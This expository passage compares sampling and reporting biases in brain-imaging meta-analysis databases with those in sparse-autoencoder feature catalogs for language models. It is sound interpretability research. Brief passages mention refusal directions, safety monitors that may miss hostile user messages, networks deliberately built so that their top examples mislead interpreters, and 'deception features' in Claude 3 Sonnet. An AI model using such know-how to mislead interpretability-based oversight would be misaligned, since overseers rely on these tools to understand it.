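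Databases include only some of the published studies. Neurosynth's developers have to write a separate filter for each new journal or publisher. The software also needs a web version of the article, not just a PDF, and a table of coordinates that it can read. Some journals have web versions only of their more recent articles, so Neurosynth probably underrepresents older work. BrainMap accepts only peer-reviewed, English-language articles that report whole-brain analyses. Outside researchers code and submit about half of its data, and the meta-analyses they plan affect which topics it covers.

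### Null results

A contrast that finds no activation has no peaks to report, so it doesn't enter BrainMap. In *Estimating the prevalence of missing experiments in a neuroimaging meta-analysis* (2020), Samartsidis, Montagna and colleagues used the contrasts that did find activation to estimate how many found none. They counted the peaks in 16,285 contrasts from 3,492 papers and found a median of five and a maximum of 98. If many contrasts have one peak, somewhat fewer have two and fewer still have three, the shape of the curve suggests how many had none.

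To extend the curve to zero, the researchers fitted standard probability distributions to the counts. In one of these, the negative binomial, the probability of no peaks is

P(0) = [φ / (φ + μ)]^φ

where μ is the average number of peaks and φ is smaller the more contrasts vary. The number of missing contrasts for every 100 published is then 100 × P(0) / [1 − P(0)]. With μ at 8 and φ at 1, P(0) is 1/9 and 12.5 contrasts are missing per 100.

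Contrasts from the same paper aren't independent, so Samartsidis and colleagues drew five samples with one contrast from each paper. The negative binomial distribution gave estimates of 11.1 to 11.8 missing contrasts per 100, and the more flexible Delaporte distribution gave 6.8 to 10.5. They cautiously summarize this as at least 6 per 100.

They also tested the method on data where they knew the answer. They divided scans of 80 people into groups of ten and analyzed 86 tasks in each group, which gave 688 small experiments. With one way of setting the threshold, 144 to 153 of these produced no findings, depending on how they grouped the people. After deleting those experiments, they estimated their number at 148 to 167 with the negative binomial and 58 to 106 with the Delaporte. With another threshold, only 4 to 10 experiments produced no findings, and the negative binomial estimates of 18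 to 25 were much too high. The method can therefore be wrong by a factor of two or more in either direction, which supports treating 6 as a rough minimum.

Missing null results on this scale have little effect on estimates of selectivity. If they are equally common for every topic, including them would lower all activation rates by the same proportion and leave the likelihood ratio unchanged. If 12 null contrasts were missing for every 100 published on pain, and none were missing for other topics, the effect would still be small. A region active in 20% of published pain contrasts would be active in 17.9% of all pain contrasts, and a likelihood ratio of 2 would fall to 1.8.

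Liloia and colleagues relied on the 6% estimate when they added random simulated experiments to test the clusters they had found for psychiatric disorders. However, the estimate comes from studies of brain activity, and they analyzed studies of gray matter. The simulated experiments also had peaks in random places, whereas a missing null result has no peaks.

### Selective reporting

Researchers may also leave out contrasts that showed unexpected effects, or analyze their data in several ways until they find an effect. The count of missing null results doesn't include these cases, which could distort estimates of selectivity much more than the missing null results do.

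David, Ware and colleagues (2013), in *Potential Reporting Bias in fMRI Studies of the Brain*, looked for signs of such practices in 1,778 fMRI datasets from 94 meta-analyses. The median dataset had 13 participants and eight peaks. Studies with more participants can detect weaker effects, so they should report more peaks on average, but the correlation between participants and peaks was only 0.003. Most studies with more than 40 peaks had fewer than 25 participants, and every study with more than 45 participants reported fewer than 25 peaks. For meta-analyses, the number of peaks rose with total participants, as expected, with a correlation of 0.62.

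One explanation is that small studies are published mainly when they have many results to report. Small studies may also have used more lenient thresholds. David and colleagues couldn't rule this out because only two of the 94 meta-analyses listed the thresholds of individual studies. The BrainMap data look slightly better, because the estimated share of null contrasts falls slowly as sample size increases. In the model that Samartsidis and colleagues used, this means that larger studies report somewhat more peaks.

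A 2018 follow-up, *Potential Reporting Bias in Neuroimaging Studies of Sex Differences*, examined 179 fMRI studies, typically with very small samples. All but 17 highlighted a sex difference in the abstract. This is a particular problem for Neurosynth, which takes its labels from abstracts. If researchers mention a topic in the abstract mainly when they found something, studies that found nothing lack the label as well as the peaks, and the topic's activation rates look too high.

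Researchers' expectations about particular regions are probably the most serious problem for estimating selectivity. Neurosynth's developers accept that researchers are more likely to look for and report emotion-related activity in the amygdala than in the motor cortex. Suppose the amygdala is active in 20% of studies on every topic. If emotion researchers always report this activity and other researchers report it half the time, the database will show amygdala activity in 20% of emotion studies and 10% of other studies. The likelihood ratio will be 2, even though the amygdala is not selective for emotion.

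The developers reply that confirmation bias is just as big a problem for single studies and other kinds of meta-analysis. That is true, but pooling makes the bias harder to notice. As a database grows, random errors tend to cancel out, but bias from an expectation that most researchers share does not, so the z-score for the false association keeps rising. BrainMap's whole-brain rule gives some protection because it excludes studies that examined only the region where researchers expected activity. Neurosynth's parser accepts any coordinate in a table, so it doesn't exclude these studies.

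### The text that trains an autoencoder

Researchers building a feature catalog train an autoencoder on a set of text, which determines what features exist. They then record when each feature fires, possibly on different text, and that text determines the feature's density, examples and label.

An autoencoder has a limited number of features, and each one improves the reconstruction only when it fires. Training therefore favors common patterns, and a less common concept, such as refusing a request, can be missed. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens. One used the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other used conversations between people and chatbots.

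Kissane and colleagues already had a direction in the model's activity that represents refusal, computed as the difference between its average activity on harmful and on harmless instructions. They tried to rebuild this direction from the features of the web-text autoencoder and, separately, from those of the chat autoencoder. They needed more than 32 web-text features to do better than a single chat feature. That chat feature fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. A similar web-text feature fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", so it seemed to track references to harm in general. They suggest that web text often mentions harm but rarely contains a harmful instruction.

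This was hard to detect from the usual quality scores. On chat text, the chat autoencoder explained 81% of the variance in the model's activity and the web-text autoencoder explained 75%. The study used one small model and only one autoencoder per corpus, so part of the difference could come from the random seed. But the chat corpus also helped with the base model, which had no chat training. An autoencoder trained on the base model's activity on chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activity on web text.

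Other gaps involve subject matter and language. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, trained an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B on educational web pages and tested it on other kinds of text. They then trained a small supplementary autoencoder for each kind of text to reconstruct what the original had missed. The table shows the share of variance explained.

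| Text | Original autoencoder | With 1,024 extra features |
|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages | 71.9% | 71.7–71.9% |
| United Nations debates | 69.3% | 77.4% |
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% |

The gap for Russian can be much smaller. Llama Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, reconstructed Russian (65.7%) nearly as well as general text (67.2%). However, features that reconstruct text well may still be poor at distinguishing one language from another. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) reports that Llama Scope's features separate languages less well than the model's raw activity does.

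The same paper compares autoencoders trained only on English Wikipedia with others trained on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in 21 languages. The multilingual features worked better for making a model write in a chosen language without spoiling its output, though the improvement was smaller for Llama than for Gemma. This evidence about selectivity is indirect because the experiments measured how well researchers could steer the models, not when individual features fired.

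A narrow corpus can reveal more detail within its subject. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 on medical text alone. These autoencoders explained about 15% to 20% more variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope autoencoders and had features for specific topics such as infectious mononucleosis. But about 94% of the 195,000 training examples were multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, and doctors' notes and patients' descriptions may use the same concepts quite differently.

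### The text that describes a feature

The text used for recording can change a unit's apparent meaning even if the unit stays the same. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. They ran the model on about 625,000 sentences from four sources and collected the ten sentences from each source that activated a neuron most strongly. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the strongest examples looked like this:

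| Source | What the sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They asked about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages for answering questions | They described events and began with a date |
| Novels | A character took out or picked up an object |

Anyone who used only one source could have written a convincing label. To check how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained a neuron's top examples, a random direction's top examples or sentences chosen at random. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

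Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the sources, which occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space. The sentences that produce the strongest responses in Quora may therefore have little in common with those in a novel. Sentences that are close together in this space also tend to have similar meanings, so the top examples from any one source look coherent. Annotators also sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

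Some directions kept their meaning across sources. The researchers checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs within a single source but only 1.9% in all four, which is still far more than expected by chance. The experiment used neurons and whole-sentence activity, so sparse-autoencoder features may be more consistent, but they are worth testing in the same way.

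A uniform corpus can also hide what a feature responds to. In an all-English corpus, a feature for English would fire on much of the text and look unselective. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) found such features by comparing 15 languages. The automatic label for one of them described numbers, dates and other elements of formal writing but didn't mention English, probably because all the examples were in English.

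Rare features need a large sample as well. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) counts how many features fire at least once as the number of prompts grows. In several autoencoders for a model's first layer, more than 99% of features fired within several thousand prompts. Coverage was lower in deeper layers. The paper excludes any feature that fires on fewer than 20 prompts, much as Neurosynth drops words that are frequent in fewer than 20 studies.

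### Matching the biases

| Source of bias | Brain databases | Feature catalogs | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular content | "Memory" in 16% of studies, "fear" in 2% | Mostly English web text | Yes |
| Content that is hard to obtain | Activities impossible in a scanner | Private conversations and documents | Partly: a model can process any text that researchers can get or write |
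| Who or what researchers study | Volunteers, often few per study | One model | No: the catalog describes that model, not a sample of models |
| Format | Articles with readable tables of peaks | Text cut into short passages | Partly: researchers can change the length and rerun the model |
| Missing null results | At least 6 contrasts per 100 published | None, because the software records silence too | No |
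| Expectations | Looking for emotion in the amygdala | Seeing a pattern in a few examples | Partly: a labeler's expectations don't change the recorded activations |

The most useful difference is that researchers can replace every density, example and label in a catalog by running the model on new text, which takes little computing. Adding features that the autoencoder never learned requires more training, but that can also take little computing. Each training run in *Multilingual Steering by Design* took about three hours on one graphics processor.

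Catalogs also lack journals' bias toward positive findings, because the software makes a page for every feature, including those that nobody can interpret. Articles about features can have this bias, since researchers choose which features to write about.

### Correcting for the sample

One remedy is to reweight the data. A researcher decides how common each topic should be and calculates

P(active) = w₁ × P(active | topic 1) + … + wₖ × P(active | topic k)

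where the weights add up to 1. This corrects for popularity, but it makes the results less precise. Suppose 20 of 1,000 studies concern fear and the researcher gives fear half the total weight. Each fear study then counts as much as 49 others, and a weighted average is only about as precise as one from 78 equally weighted studies. Reweighting also can't represent an activity that nobody has scanned. Nor can it undo selective reporting, because in that case the activation rates themselves are wrong.

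Sampling each category equally avoids the loss of precision. Andrylie and colleagues collected 40,000 to 120,000 tokens in each of their 15 languages and measured how often every feature fired in each. They rescaled each feature's rates to add up to 1 and calculated their entropy, as one can for a brain region's fingerprint. They counted a feature as specific to a language if it fired on more than 10% of that language's tokens and in at least 98% of its examples, and less than half as often in every other language. Of about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B, 540 qualified.

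The result still depends on which categories are included. The 15 languages include German but not Dutch, so a feature that seems specific to German might also fire on Dutch. A feature's precision on equal samples may also differ from its precision in practice, since real text isn't divided equally among 15 languages.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. The results are most informative if a catalog lists them separately, because the largest corpus would dominate a combined figure. Each corpus should also contain examples of the concept, not just texts without it. In experiments with images, *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) finds that features can correctly stay inactive on unfamiliar inputs and still detect their own concept poorly.

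The best remedy for a practical question is to define the population of interest and sample from it. A company that wants to monitor customer conversations can measure a feature's density and precision on those conversations. Adjusting the prior wouldn't be enough, because the feature's false-positive rate may also differ. In the earlier example of a rare concept, the feature fired on 0.1% of passages without the concept. If it fired on 1% of such customer messages, its precision would fall from 7.4% to 0.8%, even if the concept were equally rare. Neuroscientists can't use this remedy in the same way, because they have no comparable record of people's everyday mental activity.

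Another proposal is to train autoencoders on text that the model itself generates. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) argues that text unlike the model's training data can produce "fake features", which reflect the dataset rather than the model. Self-generated text suits questions about what a model tends to produce, but it may omit the strange or hostile user messages that a safety monitor has to handle.

Probes, like features, need to be tested on the target population. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for activity in Gemma 2 that distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Features that worked on one dataset transferred inconsistently to others, and the probes' performance also varied widely on new datasets.

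## What the records leave out: peaks, thresholds and top examples

Both kinds of record include the strongest responses and omit most of the others. A brain-imaging article reports the peaks that passed a threshold, and a feature page shows the passages on which the feature fired most strongly. Estimating selectivity also requires the weaker responses and the cases with no response, so the omission would be a problem even with a perfectly representative set of tasks or texts.

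### What "not reported" can mean

Neurosynth records a zero for the amygdala whenever an article's table has no peak there, whatever the reason. The amygdala may not have responded, or it may have responded too weakly for the study to detect. The researchers may have tested only other regions, or the scanner may have picked up too little signal from the amygdala.

The chance that a study detects a real effect is its statistical power. Suppose a region truly responds in 80% of pain experiments and 20% of others, and that when it doesn't respond, 2% of studies report a peak there anyway. A database would then contain the following:

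| Power | Pain studies reporting the region | Other studies reporting it | Likelihood ratio if reported | Likelihood ratio if not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detection, no false peaks | 80% | 20% | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 64.4% | 17.6% | 3.7 | 0.43 |
| 30% | 24.4% | 7.6% | 3.2 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 8.4% | 3.6% | 2.3 | 0.95 |

At 10% power, the gap between pain studies and other studies shrinks from 60 percentage points to about 5. Finding no activity loses its value as evidence even sooner. With perfect detection, it would cut the odds of pain to a quarter, but at 30% power it hardly changes them. Low power may be one reason a lack of activation in Broca's area was such weak evidence against language in Poldrack's count.

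The table assumes equal power in both kinds of study. If pain produces stronger responses in the region than other tasks do, pain studies will detect a response there more often, and low power will exaggerate the region's selectivity instead.

Low statistical power can also make a widespread effect look local. Cremers, Wager and Yarkoni (2017), in *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI*, simulated a slice of brain in which activity at 72% of the voxels was weakly correlated with a personality trait, and drew samples of 10 to 150 people. Even with 150 people, a study detected less than 9% of the real effects on average. Samples of 30 typically showed a few strong, isolated spots, much like samples from a second simulation in which the effect was strong and confined to 3.8% of the slice. Real data from the Human Connectome Project resembled the simulation with the widespread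 effect much more closely.

The simulated effects were correlations across people, which are usually harder to detect than differences between tasks. But the simulation shows that a published study may report only a small part of the real effects. At the lenient threshold that Cremers and colleagues used, every sample yielded at least one real effect. Neurosynth needs only one coordinate to include a study, so a study that missed nearly all the real effects can still enter the database.

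### Searches confined to chosen regions

Researchers often test only a few regions of interest, because fewer tests allow a less strict threshold. *ROI and phobias* (Gentili, Messerotti Benvenuti and colleagues, 2018) examined how this practice affects a meta-analysis. It covered 31 studies comparing 564 people who had a specific phobia, most often of spiders, with 485 who didn't. Of these studies, 28 used regions of interest, and seven of those had no whole-brain analysis. Only 19 cited earlier research to justify their choice of regions.

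The team then looked for places where people with phobias consistently had more activity, using ALE on three sets of peaks:

| Peaks included | Studies | Regions found |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | Amygdala, insula, anterior midcingulate cortex, thalamus, inferior frontal gyrus, basal ganglia |
| From regions of interest | 26 | Amygdala, left insula, anterior midcingulate cortex, inferior frontal gyrus and a few others |
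| From whole-brain analyses | 17 | Anterior midcingulate cortex |

Gentili and colleagues conclude that using regions of interest artificially inflates the differences between groups. This is plausible, since ALE assumes that a peak could have appeared anywhere in the brain, and a study that tests only the amygdala can't report a peak anywhere else. But the whole-brain analysis also had fewer studies, and common whole-brain corrections require a minimum cluster size that a structure as small as the amygdala may not reach. *The Influence of Study-Level Inference Models and Study Set Size* finds that ALE needs at least 35 studies to approach the reliability of a method that also uses effect sizes, and all three sets were small by that standard. The amygdala's absence from the whole-brain results therefore doesn't show that phobias leave it unaffected.

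The choice of regions also distorts comparisons between them. The left amygdala was a region of interest in 26 studies and differed between the groups in 16. Only two studies tested the left supplementary motor area, and it differed in both. A database would contain eight times as many reports for the amygdala, even though the success rate per search was lower. Two studies are too few to establish anything about the motor area, and researchers may have mentioned it only because it differed. Still, if a database recorded which regions were searched in each study, researchers could divide the number of reports by the number of searches, which they can't do with Neurosynth.

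*The case for preregistering all region of interest (ROI) analyses in neuroimaging* (Gentili, Cecchetti and colleagues, 2020) recommends that researchers publicly register their regions in advance and preferably choose them by meta-analysis, with Neurosynth and NeuroQuery as possible tools. This could create a loop in which Neurosynth links the amygdala to fear, more fear researchers test the amygdala, and their peaks strengthen the link when they enter the database. The paper also recommends publishing a whole-brain map even when the results are negative, which would help to prevent this.

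Leaving out the restricted studies avoids the bias but discards data. *Parsing variability in borderline personality disorder* excludes 23 studies to avoid this bias, and notes that researchers often don't provide whole-brain results on request. Researchers may be more likely to answer narrower questions. Eleven of the phobia studies didn't mention whether any region was more active in healthy people, so Gentili and colleagues wrote to the researchers. All seven replies confirmed that there were no further significant results.

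### Where the scanner loses signal

Air and brain tissue respond differently to a magnetic field, so the fMRI signal weakens near air-filled spaces such as the ear canals. This signal loss is worst mainly at the base of the frontal and temporal lobes, which contain most of the low-quality voxels that *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* excludes. *A number-form area in the blind* is about an area associated with recognizing numerals, which lies in or near one of these zones. A database could therefore contain few peaks in that area even if numerals reliably activate it.

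The amygdala is also deep in the brain and hard to scan, so researchers often blame the scanner when they find no amygdala response to a learned threat, such as a picture that people have come to associate with a shock. Visser, Bathelt and colleagues, in *Robust BOLD responses to faces but not to conditioned threat*, tested this explanation by combining three studies with 98 participants. The amygdala responded to faces but not to the learned threat. The scanner could evidently measure the amygdala, so the lack of a measured response to the threat is evidence that the amygdala didn't respond to it. Few entries in a coordinate database include such a check.

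### Whole maps instead of peaks

An image-based meta-analysis combines the studies' full statistical maps, which include the values below the threshold. One simple method adds the z-scores at each voxel and divides by the square root of the number of studies:

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / √k

If ten studies each have a z-score of 1.5 at a voxel, none of them will report it, and a coordinate-based meta-analysis will find nothing there. An image-based meta-analysis combines the studies' maps and gives a z-score of 4.7, which is strong evidence of an effect. In 2009, researchers applied both methods to the same 15 studies of pain, and the closest coordinate-based map had a Dice overlap of only 45% with the image-based one.

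The maps are hard to get. In May 2026, NeuroVault had 13,210 collections, of which 911 (7%) were linked to a paper, though more than that belong to published work. *Advancing image-based meta-analysis through systematic use of crowdsourced NeuroVault data* (Peraza, Kent and colleagues, 2025) traced 1,472 collections to papers as of February 2024 by searching for matching titles and for articles that mention NeuroVault. It also found that a web application had automatically created 40% of all collections to store its own results. Even 1,472 is only about 4% of the number of studies in NeuroStore.

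Most of the images aren't suitable either. Peraza and colleagues started with 238,319 and kept group-level fMRI maps that had no threshold, covered enough of the brain and named a task. Only 6,400 (2.7%) remained, largely because a few collections contain tens of thousands of maps of individual people. The researchers then tried three meta-analyses and compared the results with maps from the Human Connectome Project:

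| Subject | Maps chosen by hand | Correlation, chosen maps | Correlation, all candidate maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 10 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Movement | 30 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Emotion | 8 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

Even with the full image, researchers need to know what the contrast was. The candidate maps for emotion came from such varied contrasts that their average hardly resembled the reference. These tests also measured consistent activation, not selectivity. Measuring selectivity would require good coverage of many tasks, and the most widely shared task among the 6,400 images, in which people must respond to some signals and hold back for others, came from only 17 collections. For now, NeuroVault is better suited to checking particular results than to replacing Neurosynth.

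Researchers can sometimes estimate the values missing from older studies. *Voxel-based meta-analysis via permutation* (Albajes-Eizagirre and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method for this called SDM-PSI. According to *Magnetic Resonance Imaging Studies on Acupuncture Therapy in Depression*, the software calculates the highest and lowest effect each study could have had at a voxel, estimates the most likely value, and then fills in plausible values several times and pools the results.

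A study's reporting threshold sets bounds on the effects at unreported voxels. In a simple contrast within one group, the effect size is t divided by the square root of the number of participants. If a study reports only voxels with t above 3.5 or below −3.5, an unreported voxel has an effect between −0.78 and 0.78 standard deviations with 20 participants, and between −0.35 and 0.35 with 100. A missing voxel is therefore much more informative in a large study. These bounds apply only to voxels that were analyzed, so if a study was limited to regions of interest, the effects outside them could have any value.

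### What top examples hide

A feature catalog starts from a complete recording, so most of what it leaves out disappears when someone makes the page. A feature that fires on 0.39% of the 3.1 million tokens behind Neuronpedia's GPT-2 pages would fire about 12,000 times. If its page showed the 20 strongest examples, readers would see about one firing in 600.

Those examples can look coherent when most firings don't. Here is a hypothetical feature labeled "bridges":

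| Activation, as a share of the maximum | Share of all firings | Firings that fit the label |
|---|---|---|
| 75–100% | 1% | 100% |
| 50–75% | 4% | 90% |
| 25–50% | 15% | 50% |
| Below 25% | 80% | 20% |

All of the top examples fit the label, which would put precision at 100%. Taking the same number of examples from each band gives an average of 65%, which is still too high because weak firings are much more common. Weighting each band by its share of firings gives the true precision, 28%. A researcher who samples by strength therefore needs a histogram of activations as well as the examples. Picking firings at random is simpler. If one in seven didn't fit the label, 20 random firings would include at least one misfit about 95% of the time.

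The result also depends on the cutoff for counting the feature as active. Ignoring activations below half the maximum would raise the precision to 92%, but it would discard 84% of the firings that fit the label and reduce the firing density to a twentieth.

The Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied shows the same pattern in a real model. Even the strongest examples can be mixed. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that when annotators found a pattern in the ten sentences that most activated a BERT neuron, an average of only 6.8 sentences fitted it. In randomly chosen sets where annotators found a pattern, the average was 5.1. Which sentences count as top examples also depends on the corpus. For any two of their four sources, the activation ranges of a neuron's top ten sentences overlapped only 38% of the time. Otherwise, one source's top ten were all weaker than the other's,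 so a combined top ten would have left them out.

Research on other kinds of network suggests that mid-range examples can reveal things that top examples miss. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) examines a classifier known to rely on a pattern irrelevant to its task. Mid-range examples revealed this bias, but the strongest examples didn't. For image networks, *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) generates separate explanations for different ranges of activation, and warns that units can seem uninterpretable in one range and interpretable in another. According to *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), someone could even deliberately build a deceptive network, in which the images that most activate a unit don't show what it usually responds to.

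### Short passages and rare features

Catalogs also leave out context. The fuzzing examples stored for GPT-2 show eight tokens on either side of the strongest activation. If a feature fires on "it" when the word refers to a lie told a paragraph earlier, a labeler who reads only this window might mistake it for a pronoun feature. Showing more text would fix that, provided the model's input included the earlier paragraph.

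Passages of 128 tokens are often too short to provide the context a feature needs. In a corpus of such passages, a feature that needs at least 100 tokens of preceding text can fire only on the last 28 tokens of each passage. Its measured density would be roughly a fifth of its density in long documents, and a feature that needs 200 tokens would never fire.

A feature that fires on one token in ten million has a 73% chance of never firing in 3.1 million tokens, so an empty page doesn't mean that the feature is useless. To have a 95% chance of collecting 20 examples of a feature that fires on one token in a million, researchers would need about 28 million tokens. They would need more if the firings were concentrated in a few documents, as they would be for a feature that responds to an obscure subject.

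### Which losses can be repaired

| What the record lacks | Can researchers recover it later? |
|---|---|
| The direction of an effect, or which regions a study tested | Usually, by rereading the article |
| Values below the threshold | Yes, if the laboratory kept the map; otherwise only as a range |
| Results outside the chosen regions | Only if the laboratory kept scans that cover them |
| Effects too weak for one study to detect | Sometimes, by pooling full maps or scanning more people |
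| Signal that the scanner never picked up | No, except by scanning again with a better method |
| A feature's weaker firings | Yes, by running the model again |
| Responses to long contexts, and rare firings | Yes, with longer passages and more text |

Publishing a feature's full activations would save others from running the model again, and it needn't take much space. With 64 active features per token, 3.1 million tokens produce about 200 million nonzero values. At eight bytes for each feature number and activation, a whole autoencoder's activations would take 1.6 gigabytes. A histogram and a few hundred random firings per feature would take even less space, and would be enough to estimate precision at any cutoff that leaves a reasonable number of examples.

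Anyone can rerun GPT-2 or Gemma to see how a feature behaves at low activations, but Anthropic hasn't released the weights of Claude 3 Sonnet. Outside researchers studying that model's deception features have only what the company published, much like a neuroscientist who has only a table of peaks.
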